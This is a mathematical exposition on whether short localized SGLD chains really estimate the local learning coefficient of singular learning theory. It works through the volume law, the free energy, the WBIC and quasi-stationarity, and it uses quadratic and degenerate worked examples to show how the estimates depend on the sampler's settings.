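# Do short localized SGLD chains measure the local learning coefficient or their own dynamics?

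## What is the local learning coefficient, and how is it estimated with SGLD?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a trained neural network measures how quickly the volume of nearby parameter settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings compute the same function. For instance, if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any value without changing the output.

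Researchers can compute the LLC exactly for only a few special models. For other networks, they estimate it by starting a random walk at the trained parameters and recording how much the loss rises along the way. The usual walk is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches of data with random noise added at each step. Researchers must choose the walk's temperature, the strength of the pull toward its starting point, the step size and the number of steps. All four choices can affect the estimate, so it is not obvious how much of it reflects the network and how much reflects the walk.

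### Volume near a minimum

The vector w contains the network's d parameters, and p(y|x, w) is the probability the network gives to output y on input x. The population loss L(w) is the average of −log p(y|x, w) over the distribution the data come from. The empirical loss L_n(w) is the same average over the n examples in the dataset. The LLC is a property of L, but only L_n can be measured.

Let w* be a local minimum of L. If the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at w* has only positive eigenvalues, the loss rises like a parabola in every direction and the minimum is non-degenerate. If some eigenvalue is zero, the minimum is degenerate, and the loss along the corresponding eigenvector rises more slowly than a parabola or doesn't rise at all.

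Now take a small ball around w* in which no point has a lower loss than w*, and let V(δ) be the volume of the points in it with L(w) − L(w*) < δ. As the tolerance δ goes to zero, this volume follows the law

V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ (−log δ)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ, also written λ(w*), is the LLC, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Simple losses show what the exponent picks up:

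| Loss near the minimum | Points with loss below δ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | an interval of length 2δ^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | an interval of length 2δ^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| a parameter with no effect | the whole interval, whatever δ is | 0 | 1 |
| any non-degenerate minimum in d dimensions | an ellipsoid with volume proportional to δ^(d/2) | d/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | a cross-shaped region with area of order δ^(1/2) log(1/δ) | 1/2 | 2 |

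When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, each term's contribution to the LLC adds to the others. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) therefore describes the LLC as a count of constrained directions, weighted by how the loss rises along each. A quadratic direction counts 1/2, a quartic one counts 1/4, and an unused one counts 0. The loss in the last row of the table, which Levine (2026) uses to introduce the subject in *Math for AI Safety*, is not such a sum. Its minima form two crossing lines, and the crossing produces the logarithm.

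The coefficient is local because equally good solutions can have different values. The loss a²b⁴, for example, is zero on both axes. Near (1, 0) it behaves like b⁴ and the LLC is 1/4, while near (0, 1) it behaves like a² and the LLC is 1/2. At the origin, the LLC is 1/4. A ball around (0, 1) that contains the origin would give the wrong exponent, because the more degenerate point dominates the volume once δ is small. The formal definition rules this out by requiring that no equally good point in the ball have a smaller coefficient than w*.

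Halving an already small tolerance means it takes about λ more bits to specify the set of acceptable parameters, so a solution with a larger LLC takes more precision to specify. The LLC also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which leaves the exponent λ unchanged. It can still change the volume at any particular δ, so the invariance holds only in the limit.

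### From a volume to an average loss

Measuring V(δ) directly is hopeless in millions of dimensions, because a random point in the ball almost never lands in the low-loss set. The post *learning coefficient estimation the details* instead describes estimating λ by the method of moments. We construct a probability distribution that has λ as one of its parameters, draw samples from it, compute an average, and solve for λ.

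Suppose for the moment that L is known, and write K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) for the excess loss. Draw w from the ball with density proportional to exp(−nβ K(w)). The factor nβ is the inverse temperature, and larger values favour lower loss. How is K distributed over such draws? When m = 1, the volume of points with excess loss below t is proportional to t^λ, so the volume of points with excess loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1). Weighting by exp(−nβ t) gives a density for K proportional to

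t^(λ−1) exp(−nβ t),

which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiply the mean excess loss by nβ and λ comes out. The loss w² is an easy check: the draws are Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), the mean of w² is 1/(2nβ), and nβ times this is 1/2. With m above 1 the same recipe still tends to λ, but the error shrinks only like 1/log(nβ).

The same calculation explains why statisticians cared about λ in the first place. The local free energy is

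F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over the ball and φ is a prior density. It measures how badly this region of parameter space, taken as a whole, predicts the data. Summing exp(−nt) over the volume law gives something proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. The full expansion, for any m, is

F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a term that stays bounded in probability.

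The first term measures imperfect fit, and the second is a penalty for complexity. At a non-degenerate minimum, the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion.

In practice L is unknown, and putting L_n in its place brings in sampling noise. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, found the temperature at which the noise stops mattering. Where a point has excess population loss K, the random error in n(L_n(w) − L_n(w*)) is of order √(nK). The draws sit where nK is about λ/β. So the signal is λ/β, the noise is of order √(λ/β), and their ratio improves only as β gets smaller. At β = 1, the ordinary Bayesian posterior, the noise never washes out. On the other hand nβ still has to go to infinity, or the draws would not close in on the region where the volume law holds. The choice β = 1/log n meets both demands. Watanabe proved that, for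 a compact parameter space and under some technical conditions on the model,

E_β[n L_n(w)] = n L_n(w*) + λ/β + U_n √(λ/(2β)) + a bounded term,

where E_β is the average over the tempered posterior (the one with the loss multiplied by nβ), w* is here a best parameter in the whole space, and U_n is a random variable with mean zero. At β = 1/log n the second term is λ log n, exactly the penalty in the free energy.

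Subtracting n L_n(w*) and multiplying by β gives λ plus an error whose standard deviation is at most about √(λβ/2), if the model can represent the true distribution. For a million examples, β is about 0.072, so a coefficient of 100 would be estimated quite accurately, with a standard deviation of at most about 2. But the error falls only as 1/√(log n), and the theorem assumes exact averages over the posterior.

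### The construction by Lau and colleagues

Watanabe's average over the whole parameter space gives the smallest coefficient among the best solutions. Someone who has trained a network wants the coefficient of the solution w* that training reached. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) started from the free energy of a small ball around w* and made a series of replacements to get the estimator now in general use.

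They began with the ball. Confining a sampler to a ball is awkward, so they swapped the hard boundary for a Gaussian pull towards w*. The result is the localized posterior,

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

with localization strength γ. In a direction where the loss is constant, the Gaussian alone decides the spread, which is γ^(−1/2) per coordinate. Averaging over this distribution gives the ideal form of the estimator:

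λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

This replacement already makes the method less rigorous, because a Gaussian is positive everywhere, whereas Watanabe's theorem needs a bounded region. Lau and colleagues note that his proofs still show that the average matches the free energy of the Gaussian-localized problem, with some coefficient in front of log n. They conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work.

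Next they replaced the exact average with SGLD samples. The idea behind SGLD is a continuous random motion, the Langevin diffusion, which drifts up the gradient of the log-density while random noise jostles it. Left to run, it visits each region in proportion to its probability. SGLD takes finite steps in place of the continuous motion and computes the gradient on a random minibatch in place of the whole dataset. Writing ℓ_t(w) for the average loss on the minibatch at step t, the update is

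Δw_t = −(ε/2) [nβ ∇ℓ_t(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε η_t.

Here ε is the step size and η_t is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers, so the injected noise has variance ε in each coordinate. The first term in the bracket pushes the chain towards lower loss, with a force that grows with nβ, and the second pulls it back to w*. The chain starts at w* and runs for T steps.

The last replacement saves computation. Evaluating L_n(w_t) at every step would mean a pass over the full dataset, but the sampler has already computed the minibatch loss ℓ_t(w_t) on the way to its gradient, and for a fresh random minibatch that is an unbiased estimate of L_n(w_t). So the number that papers report is

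λ̂ = nβ (mean of ℓ_t(w_t) over the recorded steps − L_n(w*)).

One can record all T steps or only those after a burn-in period, during which the chain is still moving away from its start. Practice varies a lot. For their image classifiers, Lau and colleagues ran chains of 2,000 to 3,000 steps with γ = 1 and kept the last tenth. One language-model set-up in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used four chains of 200 draws each and no burn-in, at γ = 200 and nβ = 30. For comparison, β = 1/log n would give nβ of about 72,000 on a million examples.

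Each replacement is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the estimator without a proof that it is unbiased, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges. The evidence for it therefore has to be empirical. The main evidence comes from deep linear networks (products of weight matrices with no nonlinearity), where exact LLC values are known and tuned chains give estimates close to them.

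### Three gaps between the estimate and the coefficient

Two intermediate quantities make it easier to see where things could go wrong. Let λ_exact be nβ times the exact mean excess loss under the localized posterior, at the nβ and γ actually used. Let λ_long be what SGLD would return if it ran forever at the step size actually used. Then

λ̂ − λ = (λ_exact − λ) + (λ_long − λ_exact) + (λ̂ − λ_long).

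The LLC is a limit as the tolerance goes to zero, while λ_exact is computed from an average over a distribution whose finite width depends on nβ and γ. If the volume law holds at that width, the prefactor nβ should cancel the effect of temperature, but in practice it doesn't fully. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which compares LLC estimates with how far networks can be compressed, reports that SGLD-based estimates are sensitive to β. The Gaussian term also measures distance in the network's parameter coordinates, so λ_exact lacks the LLC's invariance to changes of coordinates.

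The definition assumes that w* is a minimum, which checkpoints from the middle of training often are not. At a saddle point, the volume of nearby points with loss below L(w*) + δ does not shrink to zero as δ does, so the definition does not apply. The estimator still returns a number there, as Levine points out, and that number can be negative if the chain finds points with lower loss than w*.

**From the exact average to SGLD's long-run average.** A finite step size and minibatch noise both shift the distribution the chain settles into, and it may not settle at all. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) collects results showing that the full-gradient version of this algorithm diverges when the gradient of the log-density grows faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so it has this problem for N ≥ 2.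 Yet SGLD estimates on such networks are often accurate. Hitchcock and Hoogland call this an open theoretical problem and think much of the answer lies in the chains' "effective support", the region they cover in practice. For these losses, λ_long has no obvious meaning until we specify the region the chain is supposed to stay in.

The SGLD chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and the estimate climbs as the chain spreads out. Stopping early therefore gives too low an estimate. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the recorded loss can mean significant underestimation.

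A rough calculation shows how large this gap might be. With no force acting on it, a chain spreads by √(εT) per coordinate. In the longer of the image-classifier runs above, ε was 2 × 10⁻⁷ and T was 3,000, which gives a spread of about 0.024. The Gaussian term with γ = 1 permits a spread of 1. In a direction where the loss is flat, these chains therefore covered around one fortieth of the width of the localized posterior. It is unclear whether this matters for λ̂. Moving further would add nothing to the average if the loss is truly constant along the direction, but if the loss starts to rise further out, the chains did not travel far enough to sample that rise.

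The answer matters because researchers interpret changes in λ̂ over training as stages of learning in which new internal structure forms, and use versions restricted to single attention heads to distinguish heads with different roles. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have applied such estimates and related methods to language models with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion. The estimates are appealing partly for safety reasons. Two networks can perform equally well on test data through different internal mechanisms, and a measure of the geometry around each solution might distinguish them.

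Most of these uses don't need the absolute value of λ to be right, only differences in λ̂ to follow differences in λ. The common precaution is to hold all the sampler's settings fixed across checkpoints. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* states explicitly that this relies on the hypothesis that the effect of temperature does not confound the comparison. The hypothesis could fail in a fairly ordinary way. Suppose a stretch of training makes the loss steeper in some directions without changing the volume exponent. A chain that was long enough to settle in those directions before will still settle, and its estimate will barely change. In a chain that was too short to settle, the loss will now rise more in the same number of steps, and λ̂ will increase, which on a plot against training time looks the same as the network becoming more complex.

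## Which distribution does a short localized chain sample?

"The local posterior" can mean the posterior in a small ball around w*, its Gaussian-localized replacement, or whatever a short SGLD run samples. These distributions differ and can give different values of λ̂. A fourth candidate is the distribution the chain would reach if it equilibrated within one basin of the loss without leaving it.

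To compare them, write

U(w) = nβ L_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²,

so that the localized posterior is proportional to exp(−U). SGLD imitates the Langevin diffusion dw = −½∇U dt + dB, where B is Brownian motion (the continuous limit of a random walk), and T steps of the chain cover a time εT.

| Distribution | Definition | What keeps it near w* |
|---|---|---|
| Ball posterior | proportional to exp(−nβ L_n) inside a small ball, zero outside | the edge of the ball |
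| Localized posterior | proportional to exp(−U) everywhere | the Gaussian term |
| Quasi-stationary distribution | long-run distribution of the diffusion, among runs that have not yet left a chosen region | barriers around the region |
| Finite-time law | distribution of w_T for a chain that starts at w* | the short run |

The reported λ̂ uses the loss averaged over all recorded steps, so it depends on the chain's distribution at each of those steps, not only the last.

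### The ball and the Gaussian

The theory connecting an average loss to the LLC concerns the ball posterior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) also states the free-energy expansion for a ball before extending it to reinforcement learning. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that Watanabe's theorem does not cover their experiments, which use the Gaussian instead.

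The difference between a small ball and a Gaussian can matter, as the loss a²b⁴ shows. A small ball around w* = (0, 1), where the LLC is 1/2, excludes the more degenerate line b = 0, but the Gaussian includes it. For this loss the exact average reduces to a one-dimensional integral. With nβ = 72,000, it gives λ_exact ≈ 0.25 at γ = 1, which is the coefficient of the line b = 0, and 0.50 at γ = 100. As nβ grows, the probability mass near w* shrinks like (nβ)^(−1/2), while the mass near b = 0 shrinks only like (nβ)^(−1/4), with an extra factor e^(−γ/2) for its distance from w*. For any fixed γ the mass near b = 0 eventually dominates, so γ has to outgrow ½ log(nβ) to keep the average concentrated near w*.

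Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, makes a related but much more general point. Larsson's low-temperature limit still holds after adding a quadratic penalty of fixed strength, which only reweights the points along the set of minima. So the conjecture that the Gaussian-localized problem has the same coefficient as the ball fails for constant γ whenever equally good, more degenerate solutions exist elsewhere, as they probably do in a deep network.

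### Quasi-stationarity in a double well

The potential U(x) = H(x² − 1)² has wells at −1 and 1, separated by a barrier of height H. In the long run, the diffusion spends half its time in each well. If H = 10 and the diffusion starts at x = 1, it settles within the right-hand well in about 0.025 time units but takes about 2,500 on average to reach the top of the barrier. A run of length 10 will therefore look completely settled, but it will almost certainly have sampled only that well.

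If we start many independent copies of the diffusion in the right-hand basin S, say 0 < x < 3, and discard each one as soon as it leaves, the distribution of the survivors approaches a limit called the quasi-stationary distribution of S. If the copies start in this distribution, the survivors follow it at every later time. *A mathematical formalization of the parallel replica dynamics* (Le Bris, Lelièvre and colleagues, 2011) applies the idea to molecular simulation, where atoms stay near one configuration for a very long time before jumping to another. *Jump Markov models and transition state theory* (Di Gesù, Lelièvre and colleagues, 2016) states that, when S is smooth and bounded, the limit exists, is unique, and doesn't depend on where in S the copies start.

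How different is it from the posterior restricted to S? Lelièvre and Nier (2013), in *Low temperature asymptotics for Quasi-Stationary Distributions in a bounded domain*, write its density as

ν(x) ∝ φ(x) exp(−U(x)) inside S,

where φ is the lowest eigenfunction of the diffusion's generator with the value zero on the boundary. Roughly, φ(x) is proportional to the chance that a copy starting at x reaches the bottom of the well before it leaves. If φ were constant, ν would be exactly the restricted posterior. In the double well with H = 10, φ rises from zero at the top of the barrier to within 2% of its plateau by x = 0.4, and only about 0.03% of the restricted posterior's mass lies below that point. The two distributions are practically the same.

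We can turn this into a general bound. Let π be the restricted posterior, scale φ so that the mean of φ² under π is 1, and let k be the rate at which survivors leave S. Then

k = ½ ∫ |∇φ|² dπ.

Let r be the relaxation rate of the same diffusion with a reflecting wall around S. By definition, r times the variance of any smooth function under π is at most half the mean of its squared gradient (this is the Poincaré inequality). Applying it to φ gives

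Var(φ) ≤ k/r,

and it follows that the probabilities ν and π assign to any event differ by at most about ½√(k/r). For the double well this is about 0.2%. So the quasi-stationary distribution is close to the restricted posterior when escape is slow compared with relaxation inside, and the ratio of the two rates controls how close.

The chain must also run long enough for its finite-time law to reach ν. Di Gesù and colleagues say this takes a time of order 1/(λ₂ − λ₁), where λ₁ = k and λ₂ are the two lowest decay rates in S with an absorbing boundary. They call S metastable when this time is much shorter than the typical exit time, 1/λ₁. They also warn that nobody can compute these rates in most practical problems, which certainly include neural networks.

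The choice of S also matters. If S is too wide, the quasi-stationary distribution may concentrate in a part of S that the chain has never visited. Le Peutrec and Nectoux (2019), in *Repartition of the quasi-stationary distribution and first exit point density*, study a class of regions with two wells and find that at low temperature the quasi-stationary distribution generically concentrates in only one well. A short chain that starts in the other well will also look stationary there.

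### Why degenerate basins are a problem

In the double well, relaxation is fast because the loss gives a restoring force in every direction. A degenerate minimum has directions without one. If one direction is exactly flat and S is the interval from −R to R with no force inside, the exit rate and the relaxation rate with reflecting walls are both π²/(8R²). Their ratio is 1 for every R, so resizing the region can't make relaxation faster than exit. The restricted posterior is uniform with variance 0.33R², while the quasi-stationary distribution is half a cosine wave with variance 0.19R². A ball that cuts across a valley of minima has this problem at both places where the valley leaves the ball.

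*Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures* (Gong, He and Shen, 2025) analyses the case where the set of minima closes up on itself, so that it has no ends through which a chain could escape. With time scaled so that the gradient's pull has a fixed strength, the relaxation time in a strongly convex well stays bounded as the temperature, here 1/(nβ), goes to zero. When the minima form a connected surface, the relaxation time can grow in proportion to nβ, up to logarithms. Crossing between separate wells takes exponentially long. Escape from a connected set of minima can therefore still be much slower than relaxation along it, but for SGLD this relaxation requires εT to be comparable to the squared size of the surface, and short chains may fall far short of that.

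The theorem also requires conditions that many networks violate. Near the minima, the squared gradient must be at least a constant times the excess loss. The loss w⁴ fails this condition because its squared gradient, 16w⁶, is smaller than any positive constant times w⁴ when w is close enough to zero. The surface of minima must also be compact. In a deep linear network, inserting any invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next leaves the function unchanged, so the minima extend to infinity.

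This is why a level loss trace doesn't establish quasi-stationarity. In the earlier example of a²b⁴ at w* = (0, 1), with nβ = 72,000, γ = 1 and the step size of Lau and colleagues' longer image-classifier run, 2 × 10⁻⁷, the chain settles in the steep a direction after about 70 steps. From then on, nβ times the excess loss fluctuates around 1/2. By Larsson's heuristic calculation for losses of this kind, it stays there because the average depends on the exponent across the valley and not on the position along it. The trace is therefore level at step 3,000, although the chain is still far from equilibrium. The chain drifts slowly along the line of minima and, by the same calculation, needs roughly five million steps to reach the crossing at the origin, after which the estimate falls towards 1/4.

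The short chain's estimate also happens to be right, since the LLC at w* is 1/2, while the fully equilibrated localized posterior gives 0.25. The chain moves so slowly along the valley that it stays near w*, as the ball in the LLC's definition requires, better than the Gaussian alone would ensure. Incomplete relaxation is therefore not always an error. It biases λ̂ downwards in a direction where the loss should be rising, but along a line of minima it can keep points with a different coefficient from distorting the estimate.

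### What convergence theory covers

All of this concerns the continuous diffusion. SGLD takes finite steps, and the usual theorems that it samples the right distribution put limits on how quickly the gradient of U can grow. Hitchcock and Hoogland find two versions of this limit in the literature. One requires the gradient to be Lipschitz, which means that its change between any two points is at most a constant times the distance between them. The other requires a function V ≥ 1 with bounded second derivatives and a constant C such that

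‖∇V‖² + ‖∇U‖² ≤ C V.

Bounded second derivatives mean that V grows at most quadratically, so this too restricts the gradient of U to linear growth.

A network with two scalar layers already violates both conditions. With the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², each component of the gradient along the diagonal w₁ = w₂ = s is 2s(s² − 1), which grows like s³, while the Gaussian term adds only a linear force. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that, for the same reason, these theorems do not apply to any deep linear network with at least two layers.

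The gap in the proofs leaves open whether the chains actually fail. *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* (Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden, 2009) proves that, for some diffusions and a fixed finishing time, the expected distance between Euler's method and the true solution goes to infinity as the step size goes to zero. The main example is a diffusion with drift −x³, where a step of size h takes x to x − hx³ plus noise. Once x² exceeds 2/h, the step overshoots zero and lands further out than it started. The next step overshoots by more, and the values grow doubly exponentially. As h shrinks, the chance of such a blow-up becomes exponentially small, but its size grows fast enough that the expected distance still goes to infinity.

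For a single short run this hardly matters. With h = 0.001, the threshold is at about |x| = 45, while the exact diffusion spends nearly all its time within 2 of the origin. The chance that noise carries a chain from there to the threshold in any given step is below e^(−500,000). *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients* (Hutzenthaler and Jentzen, 2009) shows that averages over N² runs of N steps each converge to the right answer with probability one, even though their expected values diverge. In the paper's simulation of the −x³ example, the estimated second moment at time 1 was 0.445 with 32 steps and 0.454 with 512, against a reference value of 0.453.

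The proof covers only one dimension and requires that the drift not push nearby points apart faster than some fixed rate. The two-layer loss above also violates this drift condition, because its most negative curvature on the diagonal is 2 − 2s², which has no lower bound. The proof also fixes the total running time. For a fixed step size and an unlimited run, Hutzenthaler and colleagues cite a lemma by Mattingly, Stuart and Higham under which the chain for −x³ has a positive probability of growing at least as fast as 2ⁿ for all n. λ_long doesn't exist for such a chain, although a λ̂ from 3,000 steps may still be good.

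Hitchcock and Hoogland saw a significant fraction of SGLD runs diverge at the same step sizes where the typical error was close to zero. Averaging only the finite results conditions on the runs that did not diverge, which is the same conditioning that defines a quasi-stationary distribution.

### Local results and what they would need

Some theorems describe SGLD near particular solutions without requiring global convergence. Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, bound the number of steps until the chain first comes close to a chosen set, such as the approximate local minima. The bound depends on the worst bottleneck outside that set, measured as the smallest ratio of the probability mass at a region's surface to the mass inside it. They assume a smooth, bounded loss on a compact parameter space, and their chain rejects any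 step that leaves the space. A deep linear network restricted to a bounded ball would meet the conditions on the loss. Chen, Du and Tong (2019), in *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, prove tighter bounds on hitting times with a more direct argument.

An LLC chain, however, starts at the solution, so it hits the target at step zero, and a hitting-time bound doesn't constrain how it spreads out afterwards. LLC estimation requires a bound on that spread, in particular on the average loss over the next T steps. A bottleneck argument inside the basin might give one.

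*Local Optimality and Generalization Guarantees for the Langevin Algorithm via Empirical Metastability* (Tzen, Liang and Raginsky, 2018) comes closer. It shows that, with high probability, a chain that starts very near a non-degenerate minimum stays in a small neighbourhood of it for a time that can be exponential in the dimension. This is the slow escape that quasi-stationarity requires, and it holds for the discrete algorithm. But the proof approximates the gradient by a linear function, and its time scale is proportional to 1/m, where m is a lower bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues and is zero at a degenerate minimum. The theorem also uses full gradients and assumes they are Lipschitz.

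The theorem's temperature condition is a further obstacle because it requires the squared radius of the neighbourhood to be at least a constant times d/(nβ), in units where the excess loss under the quadratic approximation is half the squared radius. With a million parameters and nβ = 72,000, the squared radius must be at least about 14 even if the constant is 1, which corresponds to an excess loss of about 7. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so no quadratic approximation will hold that far out. A version of the theorem for LLC estimation would have to count only the constrained directions. It would also have to describe the distribution inside the neighbourhood, since the existing theorem only bounds how far the chain strays.

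### What sets the effective support?

No one has yet established what determines the effective support of these chains. Hitchcock and Hoogland think convergence might be provable on a compact parameter space. Such a proof wouldn't explain their experiments, because nothing in them confines the chain to a compact set.

The four distributions suggest three possible answers, and the answer may differ between directions. The Gaussian term could limit the sampled region, which should then shrink as γ increases and stop growing with T. Rising loss could limit it instead, in which case neither γ nor T should matter much once the chain has settled. Or the chain could end before reaching either limit, in which case its width would still be growing like √(εT). For flat directions in the image-classifier run, running time is clearly the tightest limit. None of the three is guaranteed to keep the chain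 near w* in a useful sense. In one billion-parameter language model, Ji and colleagues measured an average sampled loss of 10.6, compared with 1.4 at the starting point, so that chain can hardly have been sampling a basin around w*.

A theorem that explained the successful cases would probably not require equilibrium. It would require the chain to stay in a bounded region for T steps, so that the growth of the gradient far away wouldn't matter. Within that time, the chain would also have to relax in the directions in which the loss rises, and its movement along the minima would have to stop short of any point with a different coefficient. Larsson's work is a step toward such a theorem, but it identifies a candidate for the limiting motion without proving that the diffusion converges to it. It also doesn't treat minibatch noise or finite steps.

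## What would the estimate be if the sampling were perfect?

If we could draw exact, independent samples from the localized posterior, step size and chain length would no longer matter. The estimate would equal λ_exact, which depends only on the loss, the inverse temperature nβ and the localization strength γ. This value could still be far from the LLC, and for a quadratic loss we can calculate the difference exactly.

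### Counting directions in a quadratic loss

Take coordinates x_i along the eigenvectors of the Hessian at w*, and let h_i be the curvature (the eigenvalue) in direction i. The excess loss is then ½ Σ h_i x_i², and the localized posterior is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ (nβh_i + γ) x_i²).

So the coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ). The mean excess loss in direction i is ½h_i times this variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

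λ_exact = ½ Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ).

Ji and colleagues use the same formula and identify it as half of what David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters. A direction contributes almost ½ if nβh_i is far above γ, so when every direction is either flat or well above this level, λ_exact counts the constrained directions and agrees with the LLC. If nβh_i is far below γ, the direction contributes only nβh_i/(2γ). When this holds for all of them,

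λ_exact ≈ (nβ/2γ) tr H,

where tr H is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace measures steepness. Doubling the loss doubles it, whereas the LLC stays the same.

The changeover happens at a curvature of γ/nβ. As an example, take a loss with 10 directions of curvature 1, 100 of curvature 0.01 and 1,000 of curvature 0.0001. Every curvature is positive, so the LLC is 1,110/2 = 555. At nβ = 10,000 the three groups contribute as follows:

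| γ | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Curvature 0.0001 | λ_exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 50.0 | 495 | 550 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 49.5 | 250 | 305 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 25.0 | 4.95 | 34.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.50 | 0.495 | 0.050 | 3.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.055 |

The estimate for the same minimum ranges from 550 to 0.055. The trace formula is accurate to about 1% in the last row but too high by a factor of 1.8 in the row above. The formula depends only on the ratio nβ/γ, so raising γ tenfold has the same effect as lowering nβ tenfold.

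A wide gap in the spectrum would produce a plateau, because no direction would cross the cutoff while the cutoff moved through the gap. Ji and colleagues computed the spectra of the 144 attention heads and MLP blocks in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, and found no such gap. They measured displacements relative to the typical size of the weights. As nβ/γ rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶, the sum for a typical component grew as about the 0.6 power of the ratio, as expected if the number of directions with curvature above h were proportional to h^(−0.6). Beyond 10⁶ the sum grew faster, as the bulk of very small eigenvalues came into range. The formula still gives a number for each component at each ratio, but nothing in the spectrum makes one ratio the right choice.

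### When only the Gaussian is left

When γ is much larger than every nβh_i, the variance in each direction is essentially 1/γ, so the loss has almost no influence on where the samples fall. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation γ^(−1/2) to every weight and multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ would then give essentially the same estimate without running Langevin dynamics.

This also works beyond the quadratic approximation. Under symmetric noise, the average rise in loss has a term proportional to 1/γ from the curvature and one proportional to 1/γ² from the fourth-order part of the loss, while the odd-order terms cancel. In the strongly localized regime, with noise of at most a tenth of the typical weight, Ji and colleagues used these two coefficients alone to predict the quadratic part of the estimate with a median error of 0.4% and the fourth-order part with a median error of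 1.1%. The estimate is useful there as a measure of sensitivity to random perturbation, but not as a count of anything.

The earlier language-model setting, with γ = 200 and nβ = 30, has its cutoff at a curvature of 6.7. A direction with a hundredth of that curvature contributes 0.005 to the estimate, but ½ to the LLC. Without the model's spectrum, we can't say how many directions this affects.

Strong localization keeps the sampled networks from becoming much worse than the trained one. Their average rise in loss is λ_exact/nβ, so at nβ = 30 an estimate of 30 means they are worse by an average of one nat (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), which is a lot for a language model. Ji and colleagues required sampled predictions to stay within 0.02 nats of the trained model's. If the average rise must meet the same limit, λ_exact can't exceed 0.6 at nβ = 30. They concluded that in Pythia-1B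 a localization strong enough to preserve the predictions leaves only the Gaussian. A larger nβ allows a larger λ_exact for the same rise, up to 20,000 at nβ = 10⁶, but the sampler then needs much smaller steps.

### A network that learns zero

In a quadratic loss with a fixed spectrum, λ_exact eventually reaches the LLC as nβ grows. With a degenerate minimum this can take absurdly long, even with two parameters. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculated the exact average for the loss a²b², whose LLC at the crossing is ½. With the Gaussian centred there, it is approximately

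½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577).

At nβ = 10,000 and γ = ¼ this is 0.43. Reaching 0.49 at the same γ would take an nβ of about 10⁴¹.

Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that something similar happens in ordinary networks. (SLT is singular learning theory.) The example is a small network,

f(x) = Σ a_j tanh(b_j x),

with 128 hidden units, 256 parameters and normally distributed inputs, which has to output zero for every x. Setting all the output weights a_j to zero achieves this whatever the input weights b_j are. Vaintrob took the LLC to be 64, half the number of output weights, and argued that no realistic dataset would reveal it.

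For fixed input weights, the loss is quadratic in the output weights. If the Gaussian is centred at a point where the output weights are zero, λ_exact is therefore the effective-dimension formula, ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ), averaged over the posterior distribution of the input weights, where the h_i are the 128 curvatures in the output weights. Its value depends largely on how many of these curvatures are above the cutoff.

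Very few Hermite polynomials affect the sampling, because smooth functions such as tanh(b_j x) all look rather alike. Vaintrob expanded f in these polynomials, which are orthogonal for normally distributed inputs, so the loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. Only odd polynomials appear, since tanh is odd. For input weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficient of the kth polynomial falls roughly like exp(−π√k), a rate set by the distance from the real line to the nearest point in the complex plane where tanh blows up. Once the squared coefficient is well below 1/(nβ), the kth polynomial has no effect on the sampling. The number of polynomials that matter is therefore proportional to (log nβ)², and λ_exact can be at most about half that number. At nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, about six polynomials matter, so λ_exact can be at most about 3.

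Vaintrob went further and conjectured that the estimate grows as the square of log n. The free energy would then grow as the cube of log n, rather than linearly in log n as in the asymptotic theory. The estimates followed a square law in a sampling experiment over a range of temperatures, but Vaintrob warned that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable and that the measurement could be flawed.

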